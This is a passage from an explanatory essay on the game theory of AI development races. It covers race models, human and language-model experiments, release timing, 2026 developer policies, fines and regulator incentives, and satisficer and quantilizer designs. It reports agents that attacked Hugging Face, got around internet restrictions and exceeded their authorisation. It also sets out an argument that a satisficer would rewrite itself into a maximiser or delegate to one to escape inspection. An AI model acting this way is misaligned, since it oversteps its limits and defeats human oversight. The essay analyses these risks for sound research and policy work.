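| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Han and colleagues divide the possible risks into three regions. When p is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent, developers tend to choose safety anyway. Between these thresholds, they would earn more if both were safe, but they tend to end up unsafe.

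The upper threshold comes from comparing the average payoff of each choice against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At a risk of 70 per cent, safe work earns 25 and unsafe work about 34. At 90 per cent, safe work still earns 25 and unsafe work only about 11. Han and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 players who copy whoever is doing better, and it mostly settled where this comparison predicts.

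The middle region contains two different problems. Up to a risk of 67 per cent, unsafe work is the dominant strategy, as maximising was for the two booking agencies. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a developer does better by being safe if it is sure its rival will be (50 against 45 at a risk of 70 per cent), so mutual trust would be enough to keep both safe. In the upper region, too, safety depends on what each developer expects of the other. Even at a risk of 90 per cent, a developer with an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too, since it gets 7.5 rather than nothing.

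In many repeated games, players can protect cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. A player who cheats gains once but loses in later rounds. Han and colleagues included this strategy, but it did not change the boundaries in a short race. A developer that cheats in the first round is already ahead when its rival starts to copy it, and the rival never catches up.

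If the prize is very distant, income along the way matters more than the prize, and developers mostly work safely. The simulations use a prize of 10,000 and compare races of about a hundred rounds with races of a million. In the long races, developers facing a certain range of low risks are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage speed in that range.

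That conclusion and the claim that risk-taking can be better for all apply only to the developers in the race. Their average earnings are the measure of welfare, so harm to anyone else does not count. The lower region also depends on the assumption that a prize arriving 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much. If developers cared about winning the prize but not about when, two unsafe developers would never earn more than two safe ones, and the middle region would cover every risk below two thirds.

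With more than two developers, the middle region of a short race grows and the upper one disappears, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. Market size has a different effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. Firms in a large enough market race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

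### How people and language models play the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played a version of this game, with each player acting as a company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the same game to language models in August 2026. A player receives the following payoff in each round.

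| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Player works safely** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player works unsafely** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from the earlier game, with an income of 4 to share, a safety cost of 1 and no chance that unsafe work is detected. When both players work safely, each gets 2 and pays 1 for safety, which leaves 1. Unsafe work brings a player 1.4 more than safe work whatever the other player does, and it moves the player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, so the payoffs in the table include no penalty for unsafe work.

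The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead when the race ends receives 100 units, or 50 if the players are level. A winner then risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including those from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner worked unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A player who finishes behind keeps its earnings and faces no risk of a setback.

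These rules make a small amount of unsafe work very attractive. A player who is always safe earns 59 units in a nine-round race against a rival who is also always safe. Against the same rival, a player who works unsafely in all nine rounds can expect about 12 units if the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A player who works unsafely in just one round wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent, and can expect about 99 units.

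People chose to work unsafely 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, they found that people were more likely to work unsafely after their rival had done so. For a player who had just worked safely and was level in the race, this multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

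The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker. If both players had just worked safely, a player who was ahead was less likely to work unsafely next, but this result was barely statistically significant and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the players' first moves. If a player had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that being ahead was associated with a slightly higher chance of another unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not prove cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would take without one.

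Pham and colleagues had seven commercial models play the two-company game, each against a copy of itself. Both copies chose before either saw the other's move, and a separate program kept the score. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose to work unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

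Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. In a nine-round race, those choices also give two players who act alike the higher expected payoff. At the low risk, two players who are always unsafe can expect 61 units each, compared with 59 for two safe players. At the high risk, the unsafe players can expect only 7 each. People's choices varied far more than those of any one model, so a model that matches the human average does not necessarily play like a person.

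It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The prompt also had a large effect. Changing its description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. A firm that let such a model set its pace would therefore largely be setting the pace itself through the instructions it wrote.

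In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices was 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The results from both people and models are better evidence of how players respond to the rules of this game than of what a company's board would do, because participants had no staff, reputation or regulator to consider and their setbacks harmed nobody else.

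### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Developers also compete over when to release a finished product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Nobody knows whether the products are safe. An unsafe product causes harm as soon as it is released, and its maker pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

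In an example with invented numbers, a safe product brings in 100 million dollars per period for the whole market. Each firm's product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, which would cost a firm serving the whole market 450 million dollars. Such a firm therefore loses 10 million dollars on average in the first period if it releases its product untested. Private tests would reveal every fault before the second period. The two firms use similar technology, so if one product is safe, the other has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars, for two sizes of first-mover advantage.

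| | First mover keeps 80% of the market | First mover keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 44 | 44 |
| Both release early | 39 | 39 |
| The firm releases early alone | 55.6 | 41.2 |
| The firm waits alone | 22.4 | 36.8 |

If the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both waited. If the first mover keeps only 60 per cent, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to wait, it earns 44 by waiting and 41.2 by releasing early. If it expects the rival to release early, it earns 39 by doing the same and 36.8 by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this second case to "fear of missing out". A credible promise to wait could be enough to prevent it, but would not be enough at 80 per cent, because each firm would gain by breaking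 its promise.

Similar technology makes the rush more likely when tests are accurate. If both products are likely to be safe, the firms will probably have to share the market later, so an early lead is worth more. But if private tests are poor and one product's failure would reveal a fault in the other, each firm would rather learn from its rival's release than go first. The firms may then release later than would maximise their combined profit.

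Competition can make developers too cautious as well as too hasty, judged by their own profits. But if an unsafe product would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for society if neither firm releases early, so a firm's reluctance to go first does no damage. Their model also assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing a faulty product. If the first accident were irreversible, the argument for releasing early to learn from the results would be much weaker.

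### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to delay where necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

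GovAI reports that Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

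The new promise closely resembles the first model's result for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The old promise was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always let the company drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The old promise was therefore closer to starting safe and then copying one's rivals, a strategy that does little good in a short race.

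This is good evidence that a developer with a reputation for caution felt the pressure the models describe, but it does not prove that the pressure was decisive. A company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could give the same explanation. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race is the companies' own fault, because they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In the models, the payoffs are fixed before anyone moves, but if Tegmark is right, the companies had some power to change them.

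OpenAI's conduct in the same year is harder to reconcile with a simple race. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

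OpenAI would have done none of this if unsafe work had been its dominant strategy throughout. The models can still explain its actions, because the hack had shown that OpenAI's own agents could get the company into serious trouble. That raises the private risk, which moves a developer closer to choosing safety out of self-interest. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm whose tests reveal a fault never releases the product, however strong the competition. Competition does harm in that model by leading firms to release products before they finish testing them.

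The pauses are therefore evidence that developers will stop for a danger that they have seen and that would partly harm them. They are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to dangers that are still hypothetical or would mainly harm other people. The pauses were also limited. The August pause lasted two weeks, and a company can keep working with a model it does not release.

### The race to the top

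Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that competition can also promote safety through what he calls a "race to the top". A company that sets a good example attracts customers and staff, and its rivals copy it to keep up.

There is some evidence that customers care about caution. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. But OpenAI had announced its own deal with the department within hours, so Anthropic lost a customer to a rival. The surge also came at about the time that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Customers apparently rewarded a simple public stand and were not deterred by a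 less visible change in how the company would train its models.

The evidence on staff is mostly anecdotal. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, resigned, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. A developer that loses such people loses some capability, but one resignation cannot show how large the effect is.

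Imitation of safety policies is better documented. OpenAI published a safety framework similar to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, and Anthropic's explanation in 2026 implies that it could not count on its rivals to stop when it did.

The effect of such rewards depends on whether they help a developer win the race. In the game that people and language models played, if customers paid a bonus of more than 1.4 units for every safe round, safe work would be the better choice in any single round. But a player facing a safe rival could still win the whole prize by working unsafely once. To deter that in a nine-round race, the bonus would have to be about 22 units a round at the highest level of risk and about 46 at the lowest, many times what a round normally pays.

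The result is very different if the reward counts towards winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if a reputation for safety brings in enough money and talent to make up half of the score a team loses by being safe, the effect is the same as doubling µ. For two teams with full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero if no team knows any team's capability, its own included, and from 67 to 42 per cent if every team knows every team's capability. Customers' money can buy computing power and pay researchers, so some of the reward probably does count towards winning, though a rise in app downloads does not show how much.

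## When punishment makes satisficing the dominant strategy

A government can set the size of a penalty, whereas customers decide how much to reward caution. Suppose an authority fines any travel agency that it catches using a maximising booking agent. In the original table, an agency gains 3 by replacing its satisficer with a maximiser if its rival satisfices (9 instead of 6), and 2 if its rival maximises (3 instead of 1). The expected penalty is the probability that the authority catches and fines the agency, multiplied by the size of the fine. Satisficing is dominant if the expected penalty exceeds both gains, so here it must be above 3.

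An expected penalty of 2.5 exceeds only the smaller of the two gains from maximising. An agency therefore does better to maximise if its rival satisfices (6.5 against 6) and to satisfice if its rival maximises (1 against 0.5). The market settles with one agency maximising and the other satisficing. Other travellers suffer half the harm they did before, and the satisficing agency earns less than a sixth of what the maximising one earns.

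In general, let G be the most a developer can gain by maximising instead of satisficing, across all possible choices by its rivals, and let q be the probability that the authority catches a maximiser. For satisficing to be dominant, the fine F must satisfy qF > G, or F > G/q.

### Becker's economics of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its modern form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He treated an offence as a choice that a person makes if its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the detection rate. Inspectors cost money and fines cost little to collect, so a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

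That saving depends on how offenders feel about risk. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and he noted that people with experience of the courts thought most offenders responded this way. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also casts doubt on the saving, because participants worked unsafely about as often when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They risked a setback rather than a fine, and only winners faced that risk, but a company's managers may be similarly insensitive to a loss that depends on chance.

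Becker aimed to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of catching and punishing people, rather than to stop every offence. By that standard, the expected fine should roughly match the harm, and a firm that gains more than the harm it causes may pay and carry on. Each maximising travel agency does 4 units of harm to other travellers, so an expected fine of 4 would meet Becker's standard and also make satisficing dominant. If the harm were only 1 unit, an expected fine of 1 would meet the standard but leave both agencies maximising. For systems that might cause a catastrophe, the harm is so large that a fine meeting Becker's standard should usually make satisficing dominant too.

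### The fine for one unsafe round

The two-company game that people and language models played shows how a prize changes the required fine. The following calculation, which is in neither study, treats unsafe work as equivalent to deploying a maximiser and leaves out the game's risk of a setback, so that the fine is the only deterrent.

In a single round, a company earns 1.4 more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a fifth of all unsafe rounds, any fine above 7 makes safe work the dominant strategy, because the expected fine then exceeds that gain (0.2 × 7 = 1.4).

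If there is also a prize of 20 for the company that is ahead at the end, split equally if the two are level, two companies that always work safely get 10 each. If one of them works unsafely in a single round, it finishes half a step ahead and takes all 20. If one company has already done this, its rival can draw level by working unsafely in one round, which raises the rival's share from 0 to 10. Either way, a company gains 1.4 + 10 = 11.4 from the unsafe round, so the fine must exceed 11.4/0.2 = 57.

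No single unsafe round can be worth more than this, because half a step never moves a company from behind to ahead. Two unsafe rounds can, for a gain of 22.8, but the company then risks being fined twice. A fine above 57 per unsafe round therefore deters any number of them. The table gives the fine needed for other prizes and detection rates.

| Prize | Gain from one unsafe round | Fine if inspectors catch 10% | Fine if they catch 20% | Fine if they catch 50% |
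|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 14 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 11.4 | 114 | 57 | 22.8 |
| 100 | 51.4 | 514 | 257 | 102.8 |

The experiments used a prize of 100. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the fine is then 257, about 29 times the 9 units a safe company earns, excluding the prize, over nine rounds against a safe rival.

 

The fine needed to deter unsafe work also rises with the number of competitors. Under the payoff rule that Pham and colleagues use for larger races, a company that works unsafely for one round against four safe rivals gains about 1.3 in income, and its share of a prize of 20 rises from 4 to 20. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the fine must exceed about 86.

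### Taking away the prize

An authority could instead take the prize from any company it catches acting unsafely. Against a safe rival, an unsafe round gains 11.4 but risks the prize of 20, so the threat deters it if the detection rate is above 11.4/20, or 0.57. With a prize of 100 the threshold is 0.51, and it never falls below a half. Unlike a fixed fine, this punishment grows with the prize, but it needs inspectors who catch more than half of all offenders.

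The result also depends on who gets a forfeited prize. If nobody does, a company whose rival has already worked unsafely once gets nothing by working safely, even when the authority catches the rival. It therefore has nothing to lose by working unsafely too, and no detection rate makes safe work dominant. If the prize instead passes to the other company, provided the authority hasn't caught both, a detection rate above 0.46 deters a company with an unsafe rival. The threshold for dominance is again 0.57, the higher of the two figures.

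In the race model by Han and colleagues, a caught developer similarly loses the round's income to a safe rival. With no prize and no risk of disaster, this transfer would make safe work dominant at a detection rate above 0.58. In a short race, however, a developer risks losing 2.4 to the sanction, while the prize is worth 100 a round. In their analysis, also taking the income from every later round made no difference in short races but worked as well as certain detection in long ones.

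### Punishment by other satisficers

Governments could punish agents that optimise, but so could other agents. Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote Dima and colleagues' paper, has proposed that non-optimising agents cooperate to do this. The proposal is a research aim and has not been tested, but simple arithmetic shows what it could achieve.

Suppose firms meet in pairs and earn the payoffs of a single round, without a prize. A share x of them are satisficers. Each satisficer imposes an expected loss of 2 on any maximiser it meets, at a cost of 0.5 to itself. A maximiser then loses 2x on average, while a satisficer gives up the usual 1.4 and spends 0.5(1 − x) on punishing. Satisficing pays only if

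2x > 1.4 + 0.5(1 − x),

which is true when x is above 0.76.

| Share of satisficers | Average loss of a maximiser | Average cost of being a satisficer | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.65 | Maximise |
| 76% | 1.52 | 1.52 | Neither |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.45 | Satisfice |

Such punishment creates a tipping point. If 80 per cent of firms satisfice, the remaining maximisers have a reason to satisfice too, but at 70 per cent the satisficers have a reason to start maximising. A new market with few satisficers would probably never reach the tipping point.

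A public penalty does not depend on x, so an expected public penalty above 1.4 makes satisficing dominant even for the only satisficer in the market. If satisficers also keep punishing at a loss to themselves, the public penalty must exceed 1.9, because a lone satisficer loses the full 0.5 at every meeting. A smaller public penalty can still help. At 1.0 it lowers the tipping point from 76 to 36 per cent, so a weak authority and a fairly large group of willing firms might succeed together where neither could alone.

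### Who pays for punishing

Firms that hold back bear the cost of private punishment, which is highest when maximisers are common. Each of these firms would earn more by satisficing and leaving the punishment to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, in which people who cooperate may still decline to pay for enforcement. If enough firms stop punishing, maximisers return. In the example, once fewer than 70 per cent of firms punish, a maximiser that meets mostly satisficers loses less from punishment than the 1.4 it gains.

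*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which some safe developers slow down any rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, and lose some of their own speed by doing so. They could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. When nobody works unsafely, these punishers earn the same as other safe developers, so nothing keeps their numbers up. In part of the middle range of risk, where developers would earn more if all were safe but tend to end up unsafe, the population cycles. Unsafe developers displace the safe ones that do not punish, and punishers then displace the unsafe developers.

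Severe punishment can work in this model even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it stops both developers completely, neither wins the prize, and punishers do better on average than unsafe developers throughout the middle region, which ran from 33 to 78 per cent in the earlier example. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment has to harm the punisher less than the offender, but here it only has to deny the offender the prize.

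Even so, safe work with punishment is not dominant. A punisher that meets an unsafe developer still bears its safety cost of 1 per round and wins nothing. At a 50 per cent risk of disaster, it could have earned about 37.5 a round from the prize by also working unsafely. A developer would need to expect a fair number of safe rivals before it chose this strategy.

Public enforcement moves the cost to taxpayers or, through a levy, to the whole industry. Such a levy does not put safe developers at a disadvantage, because unsafe ones pay it too. Funding enforcement entirely from fines is less reliable, because an authority that deterred every offence would have no income.

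### Sanctions that deter too much

In Han and colleagues' model, punishment also reduces unsafe work when the risk is low, even though developers would earn more if all of them took risks. The researchers call this over-regulation. It occurs when punishment is very efficient, meaning that it slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little.

Rewards avoided the problem in the same study. A rewarding developer speeds up a safe rival but slows itself down. Safe developers that accept this help without giving any do better, so rewarding developers remain rare. They still help safe work spread, because they can displace unsafe developers and then give way to ordinary safe ones. At low risk, unsafe work remains as common as before.

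However, rewards have to be large to work as well as punishment. In one example, a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and slows the giver by 1.5. Two developers that reward each other then move at 2.5 times the normal safe speed, compared with 1.5 times for an unsafe developer. Rewarding developers do better on average than unsafe ones when the risk is above 44 per cent, down from 78 per cent. Such a large reward is plausible only if sharing staff or knowledge saves far more work than it takes. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high.

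The choice therefore depends on information that an authority may not have. Han, Santos and colleagues conclude in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that rewards and punishments are much harder to set correctly here than in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game with the structure of the booking-agency table. More cooperation is always better for the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the race an authority must first estimate the risk and the speed gained by ignoring it, and data on both are usually scarce early on. In The Conversation, members of the team advise governments to start with the races likely to end soonest, which they call "AI sprints".

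Punishing only developers that break a promise is one way around the lack of information. In the model behind *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can choose whether to make a binding agreement to work safely, and those that break it face sanctions. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this with sanctions on all unsafe work. Both reduce unsafe work in the middle region, but only sanctions on broken promises do so without discouraging risk-taking where it benefits the developers.

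The example of the booking agencies shows why firms may sign such an agreement. Suppose it binds them only if both sign, and the expected penalty for a breach is above 3. If its rival signs, an agency raises its profit from 3 to 6 by signing too. If its rival refuses, signing doesn't change the agency's profit. But if each agency earned 7 when both maximised, neither would sign. Voluntary agreements therefore protect outsiders only where the firms' interests coincide with those of outsiders.

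The same objection applies to the idea of over-regulation, because these models measure welfare by the developers' earnings. A sanction that costs developers money at low levels of private risk may still be worth having if their failures harm millions of other people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes everything and leave out users and social pressures, and that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation. The models are more useful for identifying which kinds of punishment could fail than for predicting how much any real sanction would achieve.

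### Paying regulators to look

Penalties work only if someone detects offences, and whoever does that has incentives too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market of private regulators. The government sets safety targets and requires every AI company to hire a regulator. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff, which costs 1 unit and lets it catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies, or it can spend nothing and catch none. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how safely to work.

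At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, good regulators can make safe work the dominant strategy. In the model, a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The table shows a company's payoff per round, calculated from the model's formulas, when the prize is worth 100 a round and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

| | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
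|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator catches none | 49 | 60 | −1 | 30 |
| Regulator catches 60% | 49 | 44 | 39 | 19 |

Without detection, a company does better by working unsafely, whether its rival works safely or not. When a regulator is good at detecting unsafe work, the company does better by working safely in both cases (49 versus 44, and 39 versus 19). Like forfeiture, slowing an offender is a harsher punishment when the prize is larger, because it reduces the offender's chance of winning.

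Getting regulators to invest is difficult. In the simulations, when the government paid them a bounty for every unsafe company they caught, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Suppose the bounty is 1.2 and companies work safely only under a good regulator. A regulator that invests then finds nobody to catch and loses the 1 it spent, while one that doesn't invest breaks even.

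Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator 1.2 per company but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe work it should have found. A regulator that invests now earns 0.2, because its companies are safe and it keeps the payment. One that does not invest loses the payment and earns nothing. But the government needs its own inspectors to discover the missed cases.

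In the simulations, vigilant incentives did not keep every regulator investing in detection. When companies become safe out of habit, some regulators stop investing, and unsafe work returns. Regulators also stop if companies will be unsafe regardless. With a 60 per cent detection rate, a regulator that invests in such a market loses about 0.57 on average, because it often misses an offender and forfeits its payment.

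Bova and colleagues regard this retreat as an advantage over a government regulator that always enforces the rules. Regulators retreat mainly where the risk is low compared with the gain in speed, so companies would collectively lose from stricter enforcement. But a low risk to companies can still mean great harm to everyone else, and regulators would then withdraw where outsiders need them. When Bova and colleagues account for large harms to outsiders, they find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern and that larger payments and higher detection rates are justified.

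They also note that a low detection rate calls for a harsher punishment, which in this model means slowing the offender more. Shutting a company out completely would be the strongest deterrent, but they think it implausible in most cases. Microsoft, for example, still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. If companies doubt that a government would carry out its harshest threat, they will expect a lighter penalty.

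### What a firm can pay

A court cannot collect more than a firm owns. In the race for a prize of 20, the fine has to exceed 57 to deter unsafe play when inspectors catch a fifth of unsafe rounds. Suppose a firm would own 30 in all after winning, including the prize. Its expected penalty is then at most 6, well below the 11.4 it gains from unsafe play, even if the official fine is raised to 1,000. To deter the firm, inspectors would have to catch at least 38 per cent of unsafe rounds, even if the court took everything it owned.

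The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth 5 billion dollars has a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion dollars, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 50 million. Spending 200 million on a precaution that removed the risk would therefore leave the developer worse off, even though it would prevent 1 billion dollars of expected damage.

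A sufficiently large catastrophe might destroy both the court that would impose a fine and the firm that would pay it. The developer would suffer too, but the race models already include that loss. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions even though a disaster would leave every team with nothing.

The fine needed also grows with the size of the prize. In the two-company race, at a detection rate of 20 per cent, it rises by 25 for every additional 10 units of prize. A large enough prize therefore outweighs any fixed fine. Even forfeiture of the prize would fail if the winner's system made the company too powerful for its government to punish.

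These limits favour penalties that an authority can impose before any harm occurs and before anyone has won. The authority could stop a training run, withhold permission to deploy a system, or slow an offender down with additional checks. It could also require a deposit before training starts and keep it if the developer breaks the rules. A deposit solves the problem of collecting the penalty, but not the problem of firms that can't raise enough money. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued more generally that safety rules have an advantage over later claims for damages when the harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay. For such rules to deter developers from building unbounded maximisers, inspectors must be able to recognise one before it causes harm.

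## Whether a bounded system can be built, stay bounded and be recognised

A test before deployment is of little use if a system that passes as a satisficer later turns into a maximiser.

### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Stuart Armstrong argued in October 2011 that this is likely. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a system that can change its own code and is content once the expected value of some quantity U reaches a target. The argument rests on an inequality:

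E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U).

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer, which sometimes takes a different one, cannot do better on average. If reaching the satisficer's target requires a complicated plan but rewriting its own code is simple, its easiest course is to turn itself into a maximiser and carry out the plan in that form. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this strategy.

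He allows one exception, where other agents penalise an agent for being a maximiser. A fine on firms can create this exception only if it affects the quantity that the system maximises. If the company pays the fine and the system maximises only paperclips, the inequality still holds.

A commenter on the post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, so its expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Only the maximiser's expected total meets her target, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

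Suppose the show takes back an average of 0.2 paperclips from anyone who plays as a maximiser. Rewriting herself as one is then worth 8.8 and staying as she is is worth 8.5. Both fall short of 9, and the goal "reach 9" doesn't specify what she should do when she can't reach it. If she then picks the better option, the penalty has to exceed 0.5, her gain from maximising, to deter her. The same condition applies to penalties for firms, on a larger scale.

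The example depends on a demanding target. The highest expected total anyone can reach in this game is 9, and Sally can meet her target only by reaching it. With a target of 8.5 or less, she has no reason to change.

The result also depends on the kind of satisficer. Sally judges each offer as it comes. If she chose a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and so act like a maximiser in this game without changing her code. If she put no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, both ways of playing would score 8.5 and rewriting herself would gain her nothing, but an agent with such a capped utility is already a maximiser. Another commenter proposed an agent that wants the expected number to fall between 8 and 11. It would avoid becoming something that always wants more, since that would eventually take it out of the range.

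Under any of these definitions, a satisficer that cannot change its own code may still build or use a maximising helper, which may carry on after the satisficer has stopped. For example, a booking agent with a modest target could pass the search to another company's maximiser, and an inspector who examined only the booking agent would find nothing wrong.

### Sampling from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer partly to meet this objection. It starts from a base distribution, which is a list of possible actions with the probability that, for instance, a person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability.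 If q is 10 per cent, it acts as the person would in the best 10 per cent of cases.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a proxy failing, which also shows what a quantilizer can do. A system chooses among three answers. A good one and a mediocre one each have a base probability of 49 per cent, and a "hack" has 2 per cent. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack scores slightly higher than the good answer. The table shows the results of different ways of choosing.

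| Way of choosing | Chance of the hack | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top half | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top tenth | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top twentieth | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A quantilizer that samples from the top half gives up 3 per cent of the maximiser's proxy score and more than doubles the true value. If it samples from less than about the top 6 per cent, it does worse than the base distribution.

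A quantilizer's safety guarantee is that it never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If actions in the base distribution do some average amount of unmeasured harm, a top-10-per-cent quantilizer (q = 0.1) does at most ten times as much on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, though it may be a good way to satisfice. The bound also limits how often the quantilizer delegates to a maximiser. If people would hand a task to an unrestrained maximiser once in a million cases, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. But where firms already use maximisers every day, a base distribution drawn from their habits makes delegation common, so the bound gives little protection.

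A quantilizer's safety guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of choices. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and each step ranks in the top tenth of the available actions. A person choosing from the base distribution would complete the plan about once in a million tries. An agent that quantilizes each step separately could complete it every time. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

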